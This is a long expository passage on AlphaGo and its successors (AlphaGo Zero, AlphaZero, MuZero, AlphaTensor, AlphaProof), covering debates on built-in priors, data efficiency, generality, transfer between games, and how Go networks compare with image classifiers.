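An invented example gives an idea of what this crude method costs. Suppose a certain kind of move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%. With wins scored as +1 and losses as −1, the average result of games containing it is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The result of a single game varies by about 1 either way, so the average over $n$ games is uncertain by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the effect to be twice as large as the uncertainty,

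$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.02, \qquad n = 10{,}000$$

A person playing three such games a day would need nine years to notice the difference from results alone. AlphaGo's policy network played 1.28 million games in a day. DeepMind could use an inefficient form of credit assignment because it could generate Go games so quickly. The method would be much less useful for a system that had to get each result in the real world.

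AlphaGo Zero later avoided much of the waste by training its policy to predict the moves its search selected, which gave every position its own training target.

### How much the designers built in

AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games, so its patterns were not copies of human play. DeepMind described it as starting *tabula rasa*, or from a blank slate. Marcus thought this claim overstated, and set out his objection with a simple formula:

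$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing information, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be as small as possible. AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied a tree search, convolutional layers, the rules and the layout of the board. They also supplied a routine that used the board's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change who is winning. DeepMind did not use this routine when AlphaZero learned chess, because a rotated chess position is a different position. Marcus presumed that people made this choice from their knowledge of the games.

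He contrasted this with the Atari system, which used no tree search and had only the pixels, the score and the joystick commands to work with. He thought it plausible that this system could not have learned Go to the same standard, in which case some of AlphaGo's strength came from the extra structure. He suspected that DeepMind had tried this and failed without reporting it, but he offered no evidence.

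Marcus saw AlphaGo as a hybrid of deep learning and older symbolic techniques rather than something like an image classifier. This was close to the kind of design he had been advocating, but he questioned how far the result extends. He argued that if a small set of built-in parts is enough for one category of task, it should work for other tasks in that category, and less and less well for tasks further away. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on the fairness of contests between people and programs, adds that AlphaGo's successors could not learn the rules or the idea of tree search for themselves, as people can.

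A later system, MuZero, counts against part of this argument. Marcus expected that a system for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems had. MuZero handled both without being given the rules in advance. It still used convolution and tree search, which supports Marcus's view that those two parts are valuable, but it did not need a longer list of built-in parts to cover the wider range of tasks. Marcus conceded that nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

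### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave a more general reason not to judge a system by its skill at one game. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors (what it starts with), its experience (what it has trained on) and how difficult it is to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Of two systems with similar priors and experience, the more intelligent is the one that ends up with more skill. With unlimited priors or experience, a developer can produce great skill in a system that hardly generalises. On this definition, we can infer little about AlphaGo's intelligence from its win over Lee until we know what priors and experience it needed.

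*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue commenting on Chollet's paper, accepts the definition but raises doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence. A practical objection is that an inefficient learner can still become better than any person if examples are easy to get, which may matter more to someone who wants to know which tasks machines will take over.

### Whether AlphaGo needed more data than people

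Under Chollet's definition, the amount of training data matters. The LessWrong estimate that a top professional has seen 100,000 to 1 million games assumed 40,000 hours of experience by the age of thirty (forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for twenty years). It allowed about an hour to play a game and perhaps five minutes to read through a published one.

The lower figure is possible. Playing 27.4 games a day, which another participant thought was too many, would take under two and a half hours at five minutes each. The person who made the estimate described Go schools where students play and study all day and walk around watching other games. The upper figure doesn't fit the estimate's assumptions, because a million games at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, more than twice the time available.

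Other estimates are lower. One participant thought that professionals read tens of thousands of games, because they also spend time on commentaries, set problems and standard openings. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* stated that the 160,000 games in AlphaGo's human dataset were far more than any professional would encounter in a lifetime. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, a paper on what AI could learn from cognitive science, estimated that Lee had played about 50,000. If a professional sees 100,000 games, the human dataset is only 1.6 times as large, and its games were mostly between amateurs. But the policy network trained on each position about 190 times on average, over 340 million updates of 16 positions each.

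Self-play makes a much bigger difference. The table describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan, and uses 200 moves a game for both the professional and the policy network's self-play.

| Source of experience | Games | Positions used |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, lower LessWrong estimate | 100,000 | 20 million |
| AlphaGo, human games | 160,000 | 29 million |
| AlphaGo, self-play for the policy network | 1.28 million | 256 million |
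| AlphaGo, self-play for the value network | 30 million | 30 million |

AlphaGo trained on about 31 million games, over 300 times as many as the professional. Counted in positions, its total is about 315 million, only 16 times the professional's, because the value network used a single position from each of its games. DeepMind retrained the program several times before the Seoul match, and Lake and colleagues put the total by then at 100 million games or more, at least 2,000 times their estimate for Lee. If the value network still used one position per game, that ratio exaggerates the difference. AlphaGo needed more data than a professional by any of these counts, but how much more depends heavily on whether one counts games or positions.

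People also seem to learn more from each example. Lake and colleagues observed that after a few games a beginner can beat someone who has just learned the rules. Skilled players can also adapt to a different board size, a board with holes in it, or a version in which the first capture wins. Lake and colleagues did not test AlphaGo on such variants, but judged that it would have to be reprogrammed and retrained for many of them. They took this as a sign that AlphaGo did not understand Go as people do, because people know that Go has rules and a goal, and can change their strategy when either changes.

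Lake and colleagues also considered the objection that such comparisons are unfair, because an adult who takes up Go has already spent years playing other games and dealing with objects and people. Some defenders of deep learning add evolution to that experience. The researchers agreed that people start with much more, and said this was what machines lacked. Their answer is reasonable if the aim is to build a machine that learns like a person. But it also means we can't tell from the table whether the brain has a better learning procedure or just a better start. Chollet's definition requires us to account for priors, and nobody knows how to measure a person's.

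The commenter who made the LessWrong estimate thought the key lesson was speed anyway, since a machine could compress 40,000 hours of experience into a couple of weeks. It can do so when it can generate the experience itself, as in Go. Researchers have continued to treat learning from fewer games as a separate goal. In a 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked when AI could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). This was not among the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years.

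## The case that the method was general and each system narrow

"General" can describe a method of building AI systems or the systems themselves. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay from shortly before the Seoul match, Miles Brundage argued that AlphaGo was evidence of generality in the method but not in the system.

Brundage, who studied AI policy and forecasting, pointed out that since DeepMind's first Atari paper in 2013, researchers had applied deep reinforcement learning (the training of neural networks on reward) to robots and dialogue as well as games, often with little or no hand-tuning. That suggested the approach was fairly general. But each resulting system was still limited, so the field had mostly produced "general approaches for building narrow systems". He thought this kind of work might bring little progress towards systems that are themselves general. Those would need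 transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another, and research on transfer had not yet produced a success comparable to Atari or AlphaGo.

Brundage had reservations about the method's generality. AlphaGo's search used some hand-crafted features, and researchers with long experience of computer Go had designed its networks and its sequence of training stages. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had run its existing Atari algorithm on Go and got the same result. He also gave the result less weight because of the hardware, data and effort behind it. But he said he would raise his estimate of how general the techniques were if a program reached similar strength by self-play alone, or if policy and value networks produced superhuman play in other games. DeepMind reported both results before the end of 2017.

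Nielsen reached a similar position by comparing AlphaGo with Deep Blue, whose technology had proved useful for little besides chess. Besides DeepMind's Atari system, he pointed to a neural network that had learned painters' styles and applied them to photographs. He therefore saw AlphaGo as the "leading edge" of a broader development, the ability to build systems that capture intuition, rather than as a revolution in itself.

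Nielsen also warned against arguing that general AI must be close because computers could already do logic and AlphaGo seems to show that they can now do intuition. That argument assumes that all thinking is one or the other. Nielsen objected that "intuition" covers many different mental activities, and a network that judges Go positions well may be no good at the others. The same objection applies to the LessWrong commenter who divided good play into slow intuition and quick search and concluded that deep learning was supplying the missing half.

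### AlphaGo Zero

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, Silver and Hassabis (2017) contrasted it with specialist systems that rely on enormous amounts of human expertise and data. AlphaGo Zero kept AlphaGo's tree search and convolutional layers but dropped the human games, the rollouts and the hand-crafted inputs. It also merged the policy and value networks into one network, which takes a position $s$ and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and a prediction $v$ of the result.

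The first AlphaGo used search only to choose moves in play, after its networks had finished training. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training, in a loop:

1. The program plays games against itself. At every turn it runs 1,600 simulations, guided by the current network.
2. It converts the number of visits to each move into a search probability. If three moves received 1,120, 320 and 160 visits, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
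3. It stores each position with its search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 or −1 for the player whose turn it was.
4. Training adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
5. The improved network guides the searches in the next batch of games.

The loop works because the search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network would alone. The network learns to copy the search, so it can immediately propose moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better proposals. The process can begin with random weights because even a badly played game has a winner. The network can learn from those results which positions tend to win, and the search can then use its estimates to choose between moves.

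The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 \;-\; \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The third is a small penalty for large weights $\theta$, which discourages the network from memorising its examples.

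Suppose the network in this example gave the three moves probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, predicted a result of 0.2, and the player won. The first term is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$. The second is $-(0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.5 + 0.1\ln 0.2)$, or about 1.14. If the network had matched the search exactly, the second term would have been about 0.80, its lowest possible value here. Training therefore raises the probability of the first move. It would do so even if the player had lost, unlike training in the first AlphaGo.

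To vary the positions in its training games, AlphaGo Zero chose each of the first 30 moves at random, in proportion to how often its search had visited each option. Throughout the game, it also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. A new version of the network took over the self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far.

Silver and colleagues ran this loop for three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was already stronger than the version that beat Lee, which had trained for several months, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. The team also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. So playing Go at this level did not require human examples. But part of the improvement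 came from changes to the network's design. In a separate test, a newer layer design borrowed from image recognition added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about 600 more.

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace before the program could learn a different game: the rules, the scoring method, the 19 × 19 shape of the input, and the symmetries of the board and the two colours. The list is short, but without the rules and the scoring method the program could not have simulated a game or determined the winner.

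### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, did not use the symmetry routine that Marcus discussed. It predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, since chess games can end in draws, and it updated one network continually instead of holding a contest between old and new versions. AlphaGo Zero's developers had tuned the search settings for Go, but AlphaZero used the same settings for all three games, except that the amount of random noise depended on how many legal moves a game usually offers.

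Chess was a hard test of the method because it suits a convolutional network less well than Go does. The rules of Go are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points, which matches the way convolutional filters work. In chess, a queen can cross the whole board in one move, and a pawn has different options on different rows. Earlier chess programs that used MCTS had also been much weaker than those with the traditional search, which assumes that the opponent will always make the best reply. Adding a neural network changed this. Silver and colleagues suggest that MCTS averages over many evaluations, so the network's occasional large errors tend to cancel, whereas the traditional search can carry such errors straight up to its final choice.

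AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against it, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Against the leading shogi program, Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8, and against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero it won 60 and lost 40. Training was quick because the team used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games, including 44 million games of chess.

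People still had to supply the rules and decide how to present each game to the network. AlphaZero receives a position as a stack of grids, one of which, for example, marks the squares holding the player's own knights. The stack had 17 grids for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The outputs differed too, with 362 possible moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. Silver and colleagues found that training worked well with many reasonable representations. *WallZero* (2026), which applies the AlphaZero method to a newer board game called WallGo, treats the choice of representation as more important. It cites later work in which game-specific inputs sped up training in Go and improved play in chess. These views can both be right, since a method may work with a plain representation and work better with one designed by an expert.

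Plaat calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the algorithm and the network design, but the team trained a separate copy for each game, and the copy that beat Stockfish could not play Go.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out what position follows from a move. In many practical tasks nobody can write those rules down. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement with a program called MuZero, which learns a model of its own. The model has three parts:

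$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1},a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ converts the program's observations so far, such as the board or the screen, into a list of numbers $s^0$, called a hidden state. For each action $a^k$ the search considers, $g$ produces the next hidden state and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$. From any hidden state, $f$ gives move probabilities and a predicted value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search can then look many moves ahead by applying $g$ repeatedly, without using the rules.

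During training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and applies $g$ to the five actions that followed. At each step it compares its predicted reward, value and move probabilities with the real rewards, the later results and the probabilities from the search. The hidden state only has to support these three predictions, so the model can ignore anything on the screen that is irrelevant to them. The state does not have to resemble a board or contain enough information to redraw one.

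Atari games also required a change to the value target. They can last a long time and award points along the way, so MuZero did not wait for the end:

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

The target is the sum of the points $u$ from the next $n$ steps and the search's estimate $\nu$ of everything after that. Later amounts count for less because $\gamma$ is below 1. With $n = 2$, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 10 and 0, and an estimate of 50, the target is 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5. MuZero succeeded in Atari even though it had to learn partly from its own estimates, which bears on the critics' point that Go made credit assignment easy.

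MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. In Go, MuZero continued to improve with searches far longer than those used in training, as did a program given the exact rules. In Atari, extra search helped only a little and stopped helping at about 100 simulations. The team thought this might be because MuZero's learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

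The developers still had to provide a real game for MuZero to practise in, which carried out its actions and reported the score. They also used different search and training settings for Atari and board games, and trained MuZero separately for each game. The method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker, and its model assumed that an action taken in the same situation always has the same effect. MuZero therefore no longer needed to be given the rules, but it still relied on several other properties that had made Go convenient.

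### Mathematics as a game

DeepMind next applied the approach to problems that are not games by turning them into games. AlphaTensor, from 2022, looks for quicker ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The ordinary method for two 2 × 2 matrices needs eight multiplications, and in 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found one that needs seven. Every such method corresponds to a way of breaking a particular three-dimensional array of numbers into simple pieces, with one piece per multiplication. In AlphaTensor's game, a single player starts with the whole array and subtracts one piece per move until only zeros are left. The player loses a point for each move, so the method with the fewest multiplications gets the best score.

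Strassen's method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method that needs only 47, although it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of search and learned judgment, but it needed a different network and a way of sampling moves because there were too many to list. People also had to see that the problem could be turned into a game with an exact score, which no part of AlphaZero's method does.

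AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It treats a proof as a game in which the position is the statement still to be proved, each move is a proof step, and the program wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and together they reached silver-medal standard. AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's reinforcement learning with a language model already trained on text, so it did not start from random weights. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some of them.

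In 2016 Nielsen asked whether networks might soon capture some of the judgment that goes into writing mathematical proofs or stories. AlphaProof suggests that the answer is yes for proofs, which Lean can check automatically, but there is no equivalent checker for stories.

| System | Domain | Simulator | Source of reward | Separate training for each task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Given | Result of the game, after training on human moves | Only one task |
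| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Given | Result of the game | Only one task |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Given | Result of the game | Yes |
| MuZero | The same games and 57 Atari games | Learned for the search, with a real game for practice | Result of the game or points scored | Yes |
| AlphaTensor | Matrix multiplication | Given | Number of multiplications | No, one network handled many matrix sizes |
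| AlphaProof | Formal proof | Given (Lean) | Acceptance by Lean | No, but it trained further on variants of hard problems |

The source of reward changes less than any other column in the table. DeepMind removed human games and rollouts, and then known rules, but every system listed learned from an automatic and exact score. The evidence that the method is general is therefore strong for tasks that have such a score and let a program easily make millions of attempts, but there is little evidence for other tasks.

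Retraining the method for each task only partly makes up for the narrowness of each system. A defender of the method could argue that anyone can run the training again, and since AlphaZero's full training in chess took nine hours, a company might cover a wide range of tasks with one specialist for each. But those nine hours on 5,000 chips amount to 45,000 hours of chip time for a single game, and someone has to build the simulator and choose the representation beforehand. A collection of specialists also has no system for a task that nobody foresaw, whereas a chess player who takes up shogi can build on what they learned from chess. Brundage's question about transfer was whether a trained network can do the same.

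### Moving a trained network to another game

An ordinary AlphaZero network can't accept a position from another game, because its inputs and outputs have fixed sizes. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, avoided this problem by using networks that are convolutional from input to output and so work on a board of any size. They used Ludii, which describes more than 500 games in a consistent format. When a grid represented the same thing in two games, such as the positions of the first player's pieces, they copied its weights from one network to the other.

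The researchers trained each network for 20 hours on one game or variant. They then tested it on another, without further training, in 300 games against a network trained on that one from the start. A score of 50% would mean the two networks were equally strong.

Transfer worked best between boards of different sizes. Networks that moved from a large board to a smaller one usually scored below 50% but still won a fair number of games. Those that moved from a small board to a larger one often scored above 50%, and sometimes 100%, partly because training is faster on a small board, so they had completed more training in their 20 hours than their opponents. When the board's shape or the game's goal changed, most scores fell to around zero.

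Lake and colleagues had expected AlphaGo to need retraining for many such variants. A network designed to handle different board sizes can play on a new size without retraining, but most of these networks, unlike skilled human players, could not cope with a new goal.

Transfer between distinct games was usually worse, with most scores close to 0%. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, which won 97% of its games of full shogi. The two games are closely related, and the faster training on a small board may have helped here too.

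Soemers and colleagues then gave every transferred network another 20 hours of training on its new game. Many now scored about 50% against networks trained only on that game, so the earlier training had made no difference. Many others did better, especially in games where the aim is to complete a line of pieces. Some did worse, including in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Networks that had first learned a version with only diagonal connections often stayed far below 50% in standard Hex even after the extra training, because what they had learned before hindered them.

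### One network for several games

A single network can also learn several games from the start. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained one network on chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960 (chess with shuffled starting positions). The network is a transformer, the type used in modern language models, and it takes each position as a line of text. A short header identifies the game, so the input does not have to be redesigned for each one.

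Without search, the network reached an estimated rating of 2,923 in chess, and with 2,000 simulations per move it reached 3,209. These figures are rough because the scale comes from fast games that the program with search is too slow to play. The network also listed the legal moves and predicted the resulting position almost without error, so in most of the games it could serve as its own simulator. Virtually none of the positions that came up between moves 20 and 50 had been in its training data.

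So networks that play board games well need not be as narrow as AlphaZero's trained copies. But Schultz and colleagues did not use AlphaZero's training method. They trained their network on positions that existing game programs had evaluated, and they name the need for such programs as a limitation. The training data included all four games, so the experiment didn't test whether learning one game helped with another, or how the network would handle a fifth.

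More recent work has tested language models on unfamiliar games. The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) learned Minesweeper, raising its score from 25.8 to 53.5. It scored 50.4 on layouts it had never seen, so it had not just memorised the training boards. The paper also reports successful transfer to new games without retraining. But the underlying model, given only the rules, had already scored 78.9 on another game, FrozenLake, before any training.

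*Stratagem* (2026) trained a language model by self-play and tested it on three games outside its training. The model scored 0.20 higher than one trained by a rival self-play method on both Snake and Pig Dice, and 0.08 higher on Truth and Deception. In six of nine tests, including competition mathematics, training on several games gave better results than training on a single game. The comparison with the rival method doesn't show how much either form of self-play improved the original model.

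This is closer to the transfer that Brundage was waiting for than anything AlphaGo's direct successors achieved between games. However, both systems started from models that had learned from large amounts of text before playing any training games, and much of their ability to understand a new game comes from that text. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero started from random weights, and nothing they learned in one game carried over to the next.

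## How AlphaGo's networks compare with image classifiers

Some of AlphaGo's developers compared Go with image recognition more than a year before anyone on LessWrong did. Programs in the ImageNet competition sort photographs into 1,000 categories and are usually judged by their top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct category is not among the program's five best guesses. The Toronto network that won in 2012 had a top-5 error of 15.3%, and by 2014 a deeper network had reached 7.0%. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and two colleagues (2014) took these gains as a sign that large convolutional networks might do well in other "visual" domains, such as Go. All four researchers later worked on AlphaGo, whose networks receive the position as a 19 × 19 image.

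Researchers had trained small convolutional networks on Go since 1994, so what later Go researchers took from image recognition was mainly greater depth and size. In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair predicted 34.6% of expert moves with a network that had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output), but the network was too weak to play at any reasonable level. Sutskever later helped build the Toronto network and co-wrote the 2014 Go paper with three other researchers.

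### The networks of 2014

Maddison and colleagues built a network with 12 layers and 2.3 million adjustable values. Because each filter applies at all 361 points of the board, the network had 630 million connections between units. The team trained it to predict the next move in 160,000 games from the KGS server, as DeepMind later did with AlphaGo's first policy network. It correctly predicted 55% of the moves in games not used in training. Aja Huang, one of the researchers and a 6-dan player, predicted 52% on a random sample, plus or minus 5.8 percentage points.

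The researchers also had their networks play full games against GnuGo, an older program that relies on traditional search. The networks always chose the most probable move, without looking ahead.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
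| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Going from three layers to twelve raised accuracy by only 7 percentage points but cut the share of games lost from 38% to 3%. The deeper network also has more weights, so these results don't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reports a similar result, reached independently at the University of Edinburgh. Their eight-layer network predicted 44.4% of moves in KGS games and 41.1% in professional games. It won between 85% and 91% of its games against GnuGo, depending on the training data and the rules.

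They withheld the previous moves from their network. Go players often answer close to the last stone, so a network could predict many moves by learning to play near it, without learning much about the position. The 2008 network seems to have relied on something like this, because its accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8% without the previous moves.

Maddison and colleagues did include recent moves. Their three-layer network with 128 filters predicted moves in KGS games better than Clark and Storkey's (48.0% compared with 44.4%) but won far fewer games against GnuGo (62% compared with about 86%). Clark and Storkey's network was also deeper, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including recent moves. But it suggests that a network can get better at predicting human moves without improving equally at playing Go.

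### From input to output

| Stage | Image classifier | AlphaGo's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Grid of pixels, each with three colour values | Grid of 19 × 19 points, each with 48 values of 0 or 1 |
| Filters | Learned, and the same all over the picture | Learned, and the same all over the board |
| Pooling | Usual, so the grid shrinks | None, so the grid stays at 19 × 19 |
| Output | A probability for each object category | A probability for each of 361 points |
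| Label | The category that a person assigned | The move that a player made |
| Symmetry | A mirrored photograph keeps its label | A mirrored position needs a mirrored move |
| Measure | Top-5 error | Share of expert moves predicted, and games won |

Shared filters suit photographs for the same reason that they suit Go, since a cat's ear is an ear in any part of the picture. They also save an enormous number of weights. AlphaGo's match version had 192 filters in each hidden layer, so each layer held 192 numbers for every point. If every number in one layer had its own connection to every number in the next, the weights between them would number

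$$(361 \times 192)^2 \approx 4.8 \text{ billion}$$

With shared 3 × 3 filters, the same step needs only

$$3 \times 3 \times 192 \times 192 \approx 330{,}000$$

Clark and Storkey briefly tried networks without convolution and found them much harder to train, with worse results.

The designs differ most in their use of pooling, which replaces each small block of a layer's outputs, such as a 2 × 2 square, with a single number, often the largest. This discards exact positions, which does little harm in a photograph because a cat can be recognised even if it moves slightly to the left. In Go, moving one stone by one point can turn a living group into a dead one, and the output must be a particular point. Maddison and colleagues therefore left pooling out, as did AlphaGo's developers.

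Go's labels are players' moves, which are less dependable than an image classifier's labels because their quality depends on the player's skill. Maddison and colleagues dealt with this by giving their network the rank of the player whose move it had to predict. When they set the rank to 9 dan, the network won 68% of its games against a fixed opponent, compared with 49% at 1 dan.

The labels also affect what counts as good accuracy, since even a strong player predicts only about half of an expert's moves. Maddison and colleagues concluded that their network roughly matched human performance, and the expert's move was among its ten most probable moves 94% of the time. However, a network can match a person's average accuracy and still make errors that a person wouldn't. Clark and Storkey were more cautious about their network. In some positions the expert's move was not among its top 40, and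 they thought a human expert would practically always find it with that many guesses.

Rotations and reflections give eight versions of any Go position, and the best move rotates or reflects with the board. Clark and Storkey built this into their network by forcing every filter to be symmetrical. Without this constraint, a medium-sized version lost almost 2 percentage points of accuracy. Maddison and colleagues found that the constraint improved a three-layer network by 1 percentage point but did not improve a six-layer one. Silver and colleagues dropped the constraint for AlphaGo because symmetrical filters prevent a large network from picking out asymmetrical patterns. They trained on all eight versions of each position instead.

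DeepMind reported an accuracy of 57.0%, which it reached by averaging the network's predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of each board position. Without averaging, the same network reached 55.9%. Averaging took about eight times as long, and with search the slower network won only 5% of games against the one AlphaGo used in its matches, which predicted 55.4% of moves correctly.

### How one stone affects a distant group

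Convolution works best when the important information about a point is close to it, which is often not the case in Go. A connected group lives or dies as a whole, so a single stone that removes its second eye can doom twenty stones, some of them far away. Clark and Storkey expected move prediction to be hard because adding or removing one stone can completely change which moves make sense. Changing one pixel in a photograph of a cat normally doesn't change how a classifier labels it, although small changes designed to deceive the classifier can.

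In a convolutional network, each layer of 3 × 3 filters lets a unit draw on information from one point farther away in every direction. AlphaGo's policy network had one layer of 5 × 5 filters, which added two points, and eleven layers of 3 × 3 filters, for a total reach of 13 points. A unit in the middle of the board could cover all of it, but a unit in a corner could not reach the five lines farthest away. The value network did not have this limit because it had a further layer that connected to every point.

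Maddison and colleagues found that their network handled openings, corner sequences and local tactics well, but sometimes played as if it had misjudged whether a large group was alive.

### What the input contained besides stones

AlphaGo's developers made the problem easier by calculating some facts about the position before the network received it. They presented these facts as planes, which are 19 × 19 grids of zeros and ones. Three of the 48 planes marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and eight more showed how recently each stone had been played. Two were constant, one filled with ones and the other with zeros. Because the developers padded the board with zeros, the plane of ones allowed filters to detect its edge. The other 35 planes gave the following information:

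- Liberties (8 planes) showed how many liberties each stone's group had, with one plane for each number from one to seven and another for eight or more.
- Liberties after the move (8 planes) gave the number that would remain if the player moved at that point.
- Captures (8 planes) showed how many opposing stones a move there would capture.
- Self-atari (8 planes) showed how many of the player's own stones a move would expose to immediate capture.
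- Ladders (2 planes) marked the moves that would capture stones, or save them, through a ladder.
- Sensibleness (1 plane) marked moves that were legal and did not fill one of the player's own eyes.

The liberty planes contain more than local information. If a long group has its last liberty at one end, these planes mark the danger on every stone in the group, even those at the far end. This is roughly like labelling each pixel in a photograph with the size of the object it belongs to.

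The ladder planes went further. In a ladder, the attacker leaves a stone with one liberty. The defender extends into that liberty, which gives the group two, and the attacker fills one of them. The defender then extends again, at a right angle to the last step. The chase zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where extending no longer gains a liberty and the attacker captures the whole group. But if one of the defender's stones already lies in the path, the group can connect to it and escape. A stone near one corner can therefore decide a fight near the opposite corner.

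Beginners learn ladders early because nearly every move in these zigzag sequences is forced. AlphaGo's policy network did not have to work out ladders itself, because a small conventional search had already played out each one and recorded the result in two of the network's input planes. Unlike an image classifier, the program therefore looked ahead before its networks processed the input.

Silver and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57.0% with all 48 planes and 55.7% with only the raw board and recent moves. But the first figure comes from a larger network, so the extra planes account for only part of the 1.3-point gap. They also tested networks of equal size, each with 192 filters and no averaging over symmetries. The last two columns show how often each network beat the full 48-plane version.

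| Input | Moves predicted | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stones only (4 planes) | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| Recent moves added (12 planes) | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| Liberties added (20 planes) | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| All 48 planes | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

Adding recent moves to the input raised accuracy by 7.1 points but hardly improved the network's play without search. The remaining 36 planes added only 0.7 points of accuracy but raised the network's win rate from 30% to 50%. This fits Clark and Storkey's suspicion that previous moves help a network predict human moves more than they help it play well. With search, however, recent moves improved the results about as much as the other planes did.

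### Ladders without the extra planes

AlphaGo Zero's input contained the stones, the recent moves and whose turn it was, but nothing about liberties, captures or ladders. A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted 60.4% of moves, more than AlphaGo's best network did with all 48 input planes. The newer design was also much deeper. Like the symmetrical filters, the extra planes seem to have made up for the limits of smaller networks, at least in predicting moves.

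Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero learned openings, corner sequences, life and death, and the principles of territory. It learned ladders only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues. The distance a ladder can cover doesn't explain the delay on its own, because the network had 20 blocks of two convolutional layers each, more than enough to span the board.

Two explanations are more likely. First, neither side can read a ladder early in self-play, so the result of a position that depends on one is nearly random and teaches the network little. Second, most other tactics have easy versions that prepare a player for the harder ones, whereas a long ladder requires the network to get the whole zigzag right.

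Later programs trained in the same way had similar trouble. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's method, often mishandled ladders. Search reduces such mistakes, but according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), they still occur with thousands of simulations per move. KataGo, a leading open-source program, avoids the problem as the original AlphaGo did, by including a hard-coded ladder calculation in its input.

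### Memorising and generalising

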